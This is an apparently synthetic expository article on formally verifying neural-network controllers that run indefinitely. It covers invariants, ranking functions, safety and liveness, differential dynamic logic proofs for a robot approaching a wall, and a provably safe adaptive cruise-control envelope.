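# Formal verification of learned controllers that run indefinitely and output continuous control signals

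## What can be proved about a program that never stops

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a precise description of what it should do, usually with a computer to find or check the proof. Testing covers only the cases someone thought to try, while a proof covers every case the description allows, provided its assumptions hold. A learned controller is a program, today usually a neural network, that steers a physical system. It reads the system's state and returns a number such as an acceleration, a motor voltage or a dose. Its behaviour comes from training, so there are no hand-written rules to inspect, which makes it hard to verify. It is also hard to verify because it never stops, an older difficulty that would remain even if the network were three lines of ordinary code. A sorting routine ends with an output that is right or wrong, but a controller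 keeps returning numbers for as long as the power is on, so there is no final result to check.

Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four verification tools on twelve benchmark systems, one of which is a car that should hold a set speed while keeping its distance from the car in front. A small network with five layers of 20 neurons computes the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds, or 36,000 times in an hour's drive. Its inputs are the set speed, the time gap to keep, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. The output is continuous, meaning it can be any value in a range, whereas some other controllers pick from a short list of manoeuvres.

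Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Here the plant is the two cars and their laws of motion, described by an equation of the form ẋ = f(x, u). The state x holds the position, speed and acceleration of both cars, u is the command that the network computes from the state, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Each command changes the car's speed, which alters the gap, and the network takes the new speed and gap as its next input. Because of this feedback, the controller and plant together are called a closed loop.

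### If it finishes, the result is right

The theory of program proofs developed around programs that end. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) represents programs as flowcharts and attaches to each arrow a proposition about the variables that should be true whenever the program passes along that arrow. If every box leads from a true proposition to a true proposition, then by induction on the number of steps, each proposition is true whenever the program reaches its arrow, however long the program runs. Floyd credited the idea to the computer scientists Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn.

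Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, carried the method over from flowcharts to program text, with a notation that computer scientists now call the Hoare triple. In its modern form it reads {P} Q {R}, where Q is a program, P a precondition and R a postcondition. It means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. Hoare's own example divides x by y, both of them whole numbers and neither negative, by subtracting again and again:

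```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). The loop ends there because 2 is less than 5, leaving quotient 3 and remainder 2. To prove the result right for every x and y, Hoare uses the equation x = r + y·q, which is true of all four pairs. It is true at the start, since x = x + y·0, and each round preserves it, since (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q. So it is true after any number of rounds. When the loop ends, r < y is also true, and the two facts together define quotient and remainder. A condition that is true at the start and preserved by every round is called an invariant. Hoare's rule for loops makes this argument a single step of inference, from {P and B} S {P} to {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

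Nothing in the argument shows that the loop ends. Hoare's theorem about division has no precondition, so it also covers y = 0, where the loop subtracts zero forever. The invariant stays true in every round, and the triple is valid because the loop never ends with a wrong result. Hoare saw this gap and advised reading the notation with the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". The weaker and stronger readings later received separate names, which *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs* (Apt, de Boer and Olderog, 2009) defines. A triple holds in the sense of partial correctness if every run that starts in P and terminates does so in R. It holds in the sense of total correctness if every run that starts in P terminates in R.

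Floyd had already described how to prove the missing part, which is to find a quantity that every step lowers and that "cannot decrease indefinitely". In the division loop, the remainder r is such a quantity if the precondition y > 0 holds. Each round lowers r by at least 1, and the test y ≤ r keeps r from dropping below zero, so a loop that starts at r = 17 runs for at most 17 rounds. Such a quantity is called a ranking function, and textbooks also call it a variant. Floyd let it take values in any well-ordered set, meaning a set without infinite descending sequences, and remarked that pairs or longer lists of whole numbers, compared entry by entry like words in a dictionary, are sometimes much more convenient than a single count.

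The invariant thus proves partial correctness, and the ranking function proves termination. Apt and colleagues give a rule for combining the two proofs: if {P} S {R} holds in the partial sense and {P} S {true} holds in the total sense, then {P} S {R} holds in the total sense. Partial correctness is easier to prove than total correctness. Verscht, Wáng and Kaminski (2025) explain in *Partial Incorrectness Logic* that one application of the loop body is enough to check a candidate invariant. Finding the candidate takes separate work. Total correctness has no rule that simple, and termination is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle it for all programs.

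Ranking functions need extra care when the variables are real numbers, such as speeds and distances, because a real number can decrease forever and stay above zero, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A shrinking distance to a target therefore proves arrival only if each round reduces it by at least a fixed minimum amount. Otherwise the system may keep approaching the target without reaching it, or may even stall short of it. To prove convergence towards a target, control theory uses Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that decrease along every run.

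### Loops without an end

Written as a program, the cruise controller is a loop whose test is always true:

```
while true do
    read x;  u := N(x);  apply u for 0.1 seconds
```

For a control loop that never ends, neither partial nor total correctness can distinguish a network that keeps its distance from one that rams the car ahead. For partial correctness, Apt and colleagues define the meaning of a program as the set of final states it can reach from a given start. An endless loop has no final states, so the set is empty, and an empty set satisfies every postcondition. The triple with the postcondition "the cars have not collided" is therefore valid whatever the network does, and so is the triple with the postcondition "the cars have collided". Total correctness also requires the program to terminate, so it is false of every network.

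Hoare's loop rule leads to the same conclusion. When the loop test B is "true", the rule's postcondition "P and not B" is a contradiction, so any postcondition follows. The invariant P still holds at the start of every round, because its proof is by induction on the number of rounds and doesn't require a last round.

Leslie Lamport ran into the problem in the 1970s with programs in which several processes run at once. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that few such algorithms were meant to terminate, so Floyd's two kinds of property had to be generalised. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, generalised them to safety and liveness. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Partial correctness is one safety property (the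 program does not stop with a wrong answer), and termination is one liveness property. Lamport's first example is a program that runs forever and has no final answer. A producer process puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b of them, and a consumer process takes them out. Lamport uses an invariant to prove that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and b.

These definitions were informal. Lamport made the one for safety precise in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that ends simply repeats its final state, and they treat a property as a set of runs, the acceptable ones. A property P is a safety property if every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

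if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of the run σ, and β ranges over infinite sequences of states. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

"The gap never falls below the safe distance" is a safety property of the cruise controller, since the first moment below that distance proves it false. "The car eventually reaches its set speed" is a liveness property. No recording of a drive, however long, can refute it, because a car that has spent ten hours behind a tractor may still reach its set speed later. A liveness property can also describe progress over the whole run, such as a system getting ever closer to a target.

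Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, including total correctness, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every run except those that are in S but not in P. The intersection of S and L is then P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then be in S but not in P, so removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S.

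The theorem alone is weak grounds for distinguishing safety from liveness, because the same paper shows that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided a program has at least two states. The distinction is useful because each kind of property calls for its own kind of proof. Practitioners had already observed this, and *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) proved it for properties that a certain class of finite automata can specify. A safety proof needs only an invariance argument, while a liveness proof also needs a ranking function. In the division loop, for example, r falls in each round only because y stays positive, and "y is positive" is itself an invariant.

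The invariant in a safety proof is usually stronger than the property one cares about. "The gap is larger than zero" may be true throughout every drive, yet a round need not preserve it. If the gap is 1 metre and the closing speed is 20 metres per second, the cars touch within the next tenth of a second, and no ordinary braking prevents it. That state may never occur in practice, but the induction step must cover every state that satisfies the condition, including states no run can reach. The prover must therefore find a condition that implies the original property and rules out such states by relating the gap to the speed. Lamport's retrospective calls a condition that passes the induction step an inductive invariant.

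A requirement with a deadline is formally a safety property, even if it sounds like liveness. For example, "The car reaches its set speed within 20 seconds" is a safety property because a run that misses the deadline cannot make up for it later. Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, concludes that safety is usually what matters, since people want a result within two seconds and have little use for "eventually". Lampson adds that liveness proofs often count steps and so contain a time bound anyway. The benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues fit that view. They require a cart on a spring to reach a target region within 5 seconds and a simple model of a car to reach one within 10. Such requirements cover nothing after the deadline. An infinite-horizon guarantee, which holds however long the system runs, has to come from an invariant or a convergence proof.

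A controller can satisfy a safety property without doing anything useful. Lampson writes that "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec", which needs a small correction for controllers because the plant keeps moving when the code does nothing. A car at motorway speed with no braking command will hit whatever is in front of it. A car that brakes to a standstill and stays there will never run into the car ahead, even though it makes no progress. Only a liveness property or a deadline rules out this behaviour.

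### What a network verifier checks

Neither Floyd nor Hoare had a method for analysing a trained network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights. Tools that do this, called network verifiers, have appeared over the past decade. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the task in a standard form. The tool takes in a file with the network, a specification made of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, and a time limit. It then reports that the property holds for every input that meets the precondition, gives an input that violates the property, or returns no verdict. In the competition, a correct verdict earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, which reflects how little use a verifier is if its "yes" is unreliable.

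For the cruise controller, one might ask whether the network commands a deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared whenever the gap is between 40 and 45 metres, the car's own speed is between 29 and 31 metres per second, and the car ahead is 5 to 6 metres per second slower. These ranges contain infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one cannot prove the property. The winning tool of 2026, α,β-CROWN, instead passes the whole region of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes limits on each neuron's value. If the limits on the output satisfy the postcondition, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries again with tighter limits. Sasaki and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance, which is why there is a time limit.

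A "yes" from the verifier means that the Hoare triple {x is in the region} u := N(x) {u ≤ −2} holds for one round of the control loop. A feedforward network always terminates because it has a fixed number of layers, so partial and total correctness are equivalent for this triple.

Proving this property of the network is far from proving that the closed loop is safe. Take a car at the edge of the region, with a gap of 40 metres that closes at 5 metres per second. One tenth of a second later the gap is about 39.5 metres, outside the region, and the proved property no longer constrains the next command. Even if the network keeps commanding a deceleration of exactly 2, whether this is enough depends on the other car. Suppose the closing speed is 6 metres per second. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the gap stops closing within 3 seconds, after shrinking by about 9 metres. If the car ahead also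 brakes at 2, the closing speed stays at 6 and the cars collide in less than 7 seconds, even though the network meets its specification in every round. The plant also moves between commands, so a condition that holds at each sampling instant may fail in between. Conversely, a single command that violates the network's specification may do no harm, since the next one comes a tenth of a second later.

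Sasaki and colleagues distinguish the two competitions in the same way. The network competition checks open-loop specifications, which concern the network alone, while theirs checks the network and plant together. Most published work on network verification is still open-loop. One way to use open-loop verification to prove a closed-loop property is to find an invariant of the closed loop and split the induction step into two parts. A mathematical proof about f shows which commands keep the plant inside the invariant, and a network verifier then shows that the network always outputs one of those commands.

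Another gap is that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with finitely many digits. Ladner and colleagues report that whether a point very close to the boundary of a property is a counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network. Hoare's paper listed real arithmetic and input/output among the areas it did not cover, and these make up most of a learned controller.

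A proof about a controller in a closed loop can show that something never happens, that something eventually happens, or both, and neither result implies the other. A proof of the cruise-control benchmark's specification would show that the gap stays at or above the safe distance for 5 seconds, or fifty commands, from a narrow range of starting states and with a car ahead that brakes in one prescribed way. It would not show that anything eventually happens, since the specification does not require the car ever to reach its set speed.

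## A robot approaching a wall: one loop, two separate proofs

A robot driving straight at a wall shows that safety and arrival are independent. Let p be its distance from the wall in metres. Once a second, the controller reads p and sets the speed to k·p metres per second, where k is a constant, and the robot holds that speed until the next reading. It travels k·p metres between readings, so p becomes (1 − k)p. The robot starts at p = 100. It is safe if p never drops below zero, and it arrives if it comes within 1 metre of the wall. The equation does not model collisions, so p can become negative, which represents a position beyond the wall.

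| k | p at the start and after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Safe | Converges to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | yes | no |
| 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | yes | yes |
| 1.5 | 100, −50, 25, −12.5 | no | yes |
| 2.5 | 100, −150, 225, −337.5 | no | no |

With k = 0 the robot never moves. With k = 0.5 the distance halves in every round and is 0.78 metres after seven. With k = 1.5 the first command is 150 metres per second and the robot hits the wall two thirds of a second later, although the numbers in the table shrink as fast as they do for k = 0.5. With k = 2.5 it hits the wall after 0.4 seconds and the numbers grow without limit. The robot is safe for every k up to 1, including negative values, which drive it away from the wall. It converges for every k between 0 and 2. Neither range contains the other, so neither property implies the other.

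### A logic for programs that move

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, can state both properties about the same model. The computer scientist André Platzer developed it for systems in which software makes decisions at separate moments while something physical moves continuously. Its programs, known as hybrid programs, mix the assignments of ordinary code with differential equations. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds them from a handful of constructs, to which the applications below add the arbitrary assignment `x := *`:

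| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | sets x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | sets x to an arbitrary number |
| `?Q` | continues if Q is true and discards the run if Q is false |
| `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | follows the differential equation for any length of time, including none, while Q stays true |
| `α; β` | runs α and then β |
| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β |
| `α*` | repeats α any finite number of times, including none |

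One round of the robot's loop, with a clock t, is then

```
round  ≡  v := k·p;  t := 0;  {p′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1}
```

The condition t ≤ 1 keeps the robot from moving for more than a second before the controller reads the distance again.

The box formula [α]P is true in a state if P is true after every run of the program α that starts there. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P is true after at least one such run. Each operator can be defined from the other, because some run ends in P exactly when not every run ends outside P. The formula P → [α]Q means the same as the Hoare triple {P} α {Q} for partial correctness, except that α may now contain motion. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the box for partial correctness and the diamond for total correctness. The diamond matches total correctness exactly only if the program is deterministic, meaning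 it has at most one run from each state. If the program can make choices, the diamond guarantees only that some choices lead to P.

The robot's safety is the formula

```
p ≥ 0  →  [round*] p ≥ 0
```

A `while true` loop has no final states, so every partial-correctness triple about it is valid. The star avoids this problem because it may stop after any number of rounds. Each run of `round*` is finite, but the box covers all of them, with no upper limit on the number of rounds. If a robot that never halts went through the wall, it would do so after finitely many rounds, and one of those runs would end on the far side. The box formula is therefore a safety property of the endless system. It also covers the time between two readings, since the differential equation may stop at any instant.

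That freedom to stop causes trouble for arrival. The formula `⟨round*⟩ |p| ≤ 1` is true even for k = 2.5, because one of the runs stops after 0.4 seconds, just as the robot passes through the wall at 250 metres per second. The statement of arrival needs an extra test that discards every run in which a round ends early:

```
p = 100  →  ⟨(round; ?t = 1)*⟩ |p| ≤ 1
```

Now a round involves no choice, and only the number of rounds is left open. The formula is true exactly if the distance is at most 1 metre at the end of some round, as it is for k = 0.5 and k = 1.5. Adding the same test to the safety formula would weaken it, because the box would then cover only the ends of rounds.

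### The invariant rule

Proving a box over a loop takes an invariant, as in Hoare's logic. The rule in dL concludes Γ → `[α*]P`, where Γ collects what is known at the start, from three premises about a condition J:

```
start:   Γ → J
step:    J → [α] J
goal:    J → P
```

For the robot, let Γ be p = 100 and 0 ≤ k ≤ 1, and let J and P both be p ≥ 0. The program never changes k, so we can assume 0 ≤ k ≤ 1 throughout the proof. The start premise is true because 100 ≥ 0, and the goal premise is true because J and P are the same condition.

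The axioms of dL reduce the step premise to a statement about real numbers. They replace v by k·p and the differential equation by its solution, so that after t seconds the distance is p − k·p·t. It then remains to show that if p ≥ 0 and t lies between 0 and 1, then p(1 − kt) ≥ 0. This is true because kt is at most 1. A computer can complete this step, because algorithms exist that decide every such statement, although they can be very slow on large ones. For k = 1.5 the statement is false, since p = 100 and t = 1 give −50. No other choice of J could help, because the robot does hit the wall. For k = 0 the proof succeeds because the robot never moves.

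Here the safety condition is its own invariant, because the model lets the robot change its speed instantly. The safety condition may not be enough when speed carries over from one moment to the next, as in Platzer's standard example of a ball that falls from height H and bounces without losing energy. The condition that the height x stays between 0 and H fails the step premise, because a ball at height H with an upward speed satisfies it and then rises above H. The proof instead uses the invariant 2gx = 2gH − v² and x ≥ 0, where v is the ball's velocity and g is the strength of gravity. This implies x ≤ H because v² is never negative. Platzer's theorem prover KeYmaera X checks such proofs with a core of under 2,000 lines of code. The rest of the tool, including its search for invariants, can fail to find a proof but cannot make a false one pass.

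### The convergence rule

For a diamond over a loop, the invariant needs a counter. Let J(n) be a condition that depends on a number n, which bounds the rounds still to come. The rule concludes Γ → `⟨α*⟩P` from

```
start:   Γ → J(n) for some n
step:    n > 0 and J(n)  →  ⟨α⟩ J(n − 1)
goal:    n ≤ 0 and J(n)  →  P
```

Teuber and colleagues give a version in which n is a natural number and the countdown ends at exactly 0. The version here follows Platzer's *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), which adapts an older rule by David Harel to real numbers. A real-valued countdown can skip zero, for example by going from 0.5 to −0.5, so the goal premise here has to accept any n ≤ 0.

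Let k = 0.5, let α be one full one-second round, and let J(n) be |p| ≤ 1 + n/2. The start premise is true with n = 198, because 1 + 99 = 100. In the step premise, a round halves the distance to at most 1/2 + n/4, which is within the 1/2 + n/2 that J(n − 1) allows. The diamond also requires a run that lasts the full second, which exists because nothing in the model stops the robot early. In the goal premise, n ≤ 0 gives |p| ≤ 1. The robot therefore arrives within 198 rounds.

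The robot actually needs seven rounds. The bound is so loose because the proof uses only half a metre of progress per round, the least the robot gains while it is still more than a metre away. The condition |p| ≤ 2ⁿ would give the exact answer, since 2⁷ = 128 is the first power of two above 100, but it needs an exponential, and the basic language of dL has only polynomials. None of the three premises depends on the sign of p. For k = 1.5, |p| also halves every round, so the same proof, unchanged, shows that the robot arrives even though it has gone through the wall.

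The proof needs the counter because a real number that falls in every round, as p does, is not a ranking function. For k = 0.5, the distance after i rounds is 100/2ⁱ, which is never 0. The step premise of the convergence rule fails here. Under the condition 0 ≤ p ≤ n with n = 1, the robot may be 1 metre away, and a round leaves it half a metre away, but the premise requires a distance of zero. If the robot instead halves its distance to a point 50 metres short of the wall, p is 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, and never gets below 50.

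The argument works if the robot only has to come within some positive tolerance of the wall, such as the one metre used in the proof above. Outside that last metre, the robot moves more than half a metre closer each round, so it needs only finitely many rounds. The same proof works for any positive tolerance, though its bound can be loose. For 1 millimetre, it gives 199,998 rounds, while the robot actually needs 17. Since the proof covers every positive tolerance and the distance never grows, the robot converges to the wall. Lyapunov functions, covered in the section on the pendulum and the quadrotor, prove convergence without counting rounds.

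Alternatively, one can change the controller so that every round reduces the distance by a minimum amount. For example, the robot could drive at half its distance per second, but never slower than 0.5 metres per second until the wall is less than 0.5 metres away, when it covers exactly the remaining distance. Starting from 100 metres, it is 0.78 metres from the wall after seven rounds, 0.28 after eight and exactly 0 after nine. These figures assume exact arithmetic, and the section on fixed-point hardware deals with rounding.

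### When the controller has no allowed action

A box formula is about every run, so it is true if there are no runs. The axiom for tests makes this explicit: [?Q]P is equivalent to Q → P, which is true whenever Q is false. Suppose a designer replaces the robot's fixed rule with a condition on its speed. The speed must be at least 1 metre per second, so that the robot makes progress, and at most p, so that it cannot overshoot within a second:

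```
v := *;  ?(1 ≤ v ≤ p)
```

The invariant p ≥ 0 passes all three premises, and the robot is provably safe. But half a metre from the wall, no number is both at least 1 and at most 0.5, so every run ends at the test. From that state, the box formula is true for any postcondition, including both "the robot is in front of the wall" and "the robot is behind it". A real robot's motor would still receive some command, and the theorem does not cover what happens then.

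Such gaps are easy to write by accident. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues warn of them in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, using a program that has one branch for x ≥ 5 and another for x ≤ 0, both of which set x to 2. After one round, neither branch applies and the program is stuck.

Differential equations can hide the same fault, because a run can follow an equation only while the condition after the & sign is true. Adding p ≥ 0 to the robot's equation makes the box formula provable for k = 2.5, because the model now discards all motion beyond the wall. Platzer's ball has the condition x ≥ 0 for a good reason, since the ground stops the ball and the program then reverses its speed. A wall would stop the robot too, but the proof should rule out that collision.

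The remedy is to prove a diamond formula as well as the box formula. The formula J → ⟨round; ?t = 1⟩ true means that from every state in the invariant the program can complete at least one full round. It fails for the speed condition above wherever p is less than 1, and it fails for k = 2.5 with the added p ≥ 0, because the motion has to stop after 0.4 seconds. To repair the speed condition, the designer can let the robot stop. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, recall a small model that works this way. If the distance is at least T·V, the robot may choose any speed up to its maximum V for at most T seconds, and it may choose speed 0 at any time. The model is safe because the robot covers at most T·V metres before it decides again, and it never gets stuck because stopping is always possible. A rule like this, which allows a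 set of actions proved safe in each state, is a control envelope. But a robot that always chooses speed 0 also obeys it, so obeying the envelope does not guarantee that a robot arrives.

### Arrival without rounds

If the controller adjusts the speed continuously instead of once a second, the robot obeys p′ = −p/2 and there are no rounds to count. Tan and Platzer (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Liveness for Differential Equations*, use a minimum rate in place of the counter. If the goal is q ≥ 0, and q grows at a rate of at least some constant ε > 0 whenever it is negative, then the system reaches the goal, provided that the solution exists for long enough. For the robot, q = 1 − p starts at −99 and grows at p/2, which is more than 0.5 while the robot is more than a metre away. The robot therefore reaches the goal within 198 seconds, the same loose bound as before. The true time is about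 9.2 seconds.

The rate must stay at or above some positive constant, because a rate that is positive but shrinks towards zero is not enough. Tan and Platzer illustrate this with the system u′ = −v − u, v′ = u − v, whose solutions spiral in towards the origin. The squared distance from the origin, u² + v², shrinks at the rate 2(u² + v²). If the system starts on the circle where u² + v² = 1, the rule proves that it reaches the circle where u² + v² = 1/4 within 1.5 seconds, because the rate is at least 1/2 until then. The same calculation cannot prove that the system reaches the origin, because the rate falls towards zero as it approaches, and no solution from the outer circle ever gets there.

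The proviso about existence matters because a solution can grow without bound in finite time. Take u′ = u² and v′ = 1, starting from u = 1 and v = 0, with the goal v = 2. Here u equals 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1, so the joint solution ends after one second, but v would take two seconds to reach 2. A rule in an earlier paper on controller synthesis lacked the condition that excludes this case, so it would allow a false proof that v reaches 2.

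Tan and Platzer also found an error in Platzer's own work. A 2010 rule for proving that motion reaches a goal without leaving a permitted region is unsound unless the goal is false at the start. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second along a track, u′ = 1, with the permitted region u ≤ 1 and the goal u ≥ 1. One premise of the rule, a box formula, is that the robot stays in the region as long as it has not passed the goal line. The other is that it approaches the line at a constant rate. Both are true, and the rule concludes that the robot arrives from any starting position. But a robot starting at u = 2 is already outside the region, so it has no permitted run. The diamond formula in the conclusion is therefore false, even though the box premise is true because there is no run to violate it. Assuming that the goal is false at the start, here u < 1, rules out this case.

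The old rule also failed at boundaries. If the goal is u > 1 and the region is still u ≤ 1, both premises are true again, yet no position lies in both sets. Tan and Platzer therefore require the region to contain all of its boundary if the goal uses ≥, and none of it if the goal uses >.

They examined five published arguments and had to correct four. They add that the errors do not diminish the earlier work, which is fair, since most of the repairs add a single missing condition. But specialists wrote these proofs, the equations were short, and the mistakes still got published, which is a good reason to have a computer check arguments about arrival. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations*, built the corrected rules into KeYmaera X. They changed about 155 lines of the code its correctness depends on and put the other 1,500 or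 so lines outside it.

The longer paper also proves that solutions exist. Engineers usually assume this because mechanical systems continue to exist over time, but an equation can be a poor model outside its intended range. For example, v′ = −v² describes a particle slowed by air resistance, and its solutions last forever when v is positive. When v is negative, the same term speeds the particle up, and its speed becomes infinite in finite time. A proof of existence has to state the assumption v > 0, which would otherwise go unmentioned.

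### A vehicle that can reach its waypoint

Bohrer and colleagues proved both safety and arrival for a robot that steers and accelerates in two dimensions. A planner supplies waypoints, each with a position, a path curvature and lower and upper speed limits, and the robot reaches a waypoint when it comes within a tolerance ε of it. At least once every T seconds, the controller picks an acceleration between −B, the hardest braking, and A. It may pick any value that either keeps the robot within the speed limits or leaves enough distance to return to them before the waypoint. The proofs treat A, B, T and ε as symbols, so they cover all positive values.

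The safety theorem is a box formula over the loop, meaning that after every run, if the robot is within ε of the waypoint, its speed is within the limits. The loop invariant is that the robot stays within a band around the planned path and that full braking or full acceleration would still bring its speed within the limits in time. The theorem does not cover collisions, which depend on whether the planner chose safe waypoints.

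The arrival theorem puts a diamond inside a box. In outline, with x for how far ahead the waypoint lies, it reads:

```
[(control; motion)*] ( v > 0 and x > 0  →
    ⟨(choose acceleration; motion)*⟩ (within ε and within speed limits) )
```

If the robot is still moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations takes it there, however long it has been driving. The proof constructs this sequence. If the robot is too slow, it accelerates fully, and the gap to the lower speed limit shrinks at the constant rate A. If it is too fast, it brakes fully, and its excess speed shrinks at the constant rate B. Once its speed is within the limits, the robot holds that speed, and the squared distance to the waypoint falls until the robot is within the tolerance. The arrival proof reuses the safety invariant but still needed 589 manual interactions with KeYmaera X and 225,607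 automatic steps, compared with 279 and 53,883 for the safety proof.

The theorem shows that the envelope never traps the robot, which is a much stronger guarantee than the existence of a single allowed action. It does not show that every controller that stays inside the envelope gets the robot to its waypoint. A robot that stands still far from its waypoint passes the test in every cycle because it still has room to speed up, so it can stay there forever. Bohrer and colleagues remark that "a motionless robot is technically safe". In simulation, they used the proved test as a monitor that overrides an unverified controller whenever its choice fails. No run violated safety, but a crude controller that switched between hard left and hard right never completed the fastest of three tracks.

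A second check in the simulations compared the observed motion with the model's equations to measure how often the model's assumptions were true. For the slowest of three smoother controllers, this check failed 4 percent of the time on one track and 8 percent on another, both at speeds below 7 metres per second. On the fastest track, at nearly 30 metres per second, it failed 66 percent of the time. The theorems did not apply when the check failed, so the absence of accidents at those moments is evidence from testing only.

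Kopylov and colleagues studied the same task for a neural network that drives a military off-road vehicle, and proved a weaker result about arrival. Their theorems show that permitted actions keep the vehicle in a safe region, and that in every safe state the vehicle either has reached the waypoint or has a permitted steering angle available for some period D > 0. This rules out a system that is safe only because it permits no action, but the theorems include no quantity that decreases as the vehicle approaches the waypoint. A vehicle that stands still in the safe region stays there forever. Even if the vehicle moves, the theorem sets no minimum for D, so the periods could shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/4 seconds and add up to no more than two seconds of guaranteed driving. The evidence for arrival comes from simulation, where the network reached over 99 percent of randomly chosen feasible waypoints.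 The real vehicle responded less quickly and accurately than the simulated one, so the researchers retrained the network in a more realistic simulation. The proved safety net worked in the first simulation, but they could not yet use it on the real vehicle, whose behavior differed too much from the simple model used in the proof.

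## Adaptive cruise control: carrying a safety proof over to a neural network

Bohrer and colleagues enforced their envelope with a monitor while the robot was driving. A monitor works with any controller, but it must run as long as the vehicle does and needs a fallback command that is safe in every situation. The alternative is to prove in advance that a network will never take the vehicle outside the envelope, so it can drive unmonitored. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced a method for this called VerSAILLE. It needs one proof in dL and one run of a network verifier, and the resulting guarantee has no time limit. The paper's running example is a cruise controller.

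### The car and its envelope

The model assumes that the car in front drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, v the closing speed and a the acceleration of the car behind. The network reads p and v and returns a, which can be any real number between −B (full braking) and A (full acceleration). The car is safe if p > 0 at all times. The controller acts at least once every T seconds, so one round of the loop is

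```
round  ≡  control;  t := 0;  {p′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}
```

For the proof, `control` is not the network but an envelope with three options:

```
control  ≡  a := −B
         ∪  (a := 0;  ?(2B(p − vT) > v²))
         ∪  (a := *;  ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A  and  2B(p − vT − aT²/2) > (v + aT)²  and  C))
```

These tests come from the braking distance. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before it stops closing. The envelope always permits full braking, and it permits any other command only if the gap will still exceed the braking distance after T seconds. Condition C covers a car that brakes so gently that the gap shrinks to zero and opens again within a single round, which would go undetected if the gap were checked only at the end of the round.

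The invariant is 2Bp > v², meaning that the gap exceeds the braking distance. It implies p > 0 because v² is never negative. The step premise depends on the margin 2Bp − v², which changes at the rate −2v(B + a). Under full braking, a = −B and the margin is constant. Under any other command B + a is positive, so the margin falls while the cars are closing and rises while they are separating. Its lowest value in a round therefore occurs at the start, at the end, or at the moment when closing turns into separating. The margin is positive at the start by the invariant, at the end by the main test, and at the turning point by C. Teuber and colleagues print the invariant with ≥, but p > 0 requires the strict version, because a car that starts with 2Bp = v² and brakes fully comes to rest with a gap of zero.

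Suppose that a car can brake and accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared, that its controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and that it is 12 metres behind a car it is approaching at 10 metres per second:

| Round | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Permitted commands (m/s²) | Command chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 | −5 to 4.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 10 | −5 to just below 0 | −1 |
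| 3 | 10.005 | 9.9 | 9.801 | −5 to −3.95 | −4 |
| 4 | 9.035 | 9.5 | 9.025 | −5 to −4.95 | −5 |

In the first round the car can safely accelerate. By the fourth, the gap is only a centimetre longer than the braking distance, and the car has to brake almost as hard as it can. If it brakes fully from then on, the gap stops shrinking 1.9 seconds later, at one centimetre. The early rounds leave the car with fewer safe commands, but at least one always remains.

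### From the envelope to a question about the network

A network verifier cannot read a hybrid program. It needs a condition on numbers, and a method called ModelPlex derives one from the envelope. ModelPlex writes a⁺ for the value of a after the controller has acted, and it uses the proof rules of dL to compute a formula over the old and new values, called the controller monitor. Whenever the monitor is true, the envelope has a run that makes exactly this change. For the cruise controller, the monitor is

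```
    a⁺ = −B
or  (a⁺ = 0  and  2B(p − vT) > v²)
or  (−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A  and  2B(p − vT − a⁺T²/2) > (v + a⁺T)²  and  C)
```

with a⁺ in place of a in C as well. It closely resembles the program because the program is so simple. A program with several nested decisions gives a much longer formula, which is easy to get wrong by hand.

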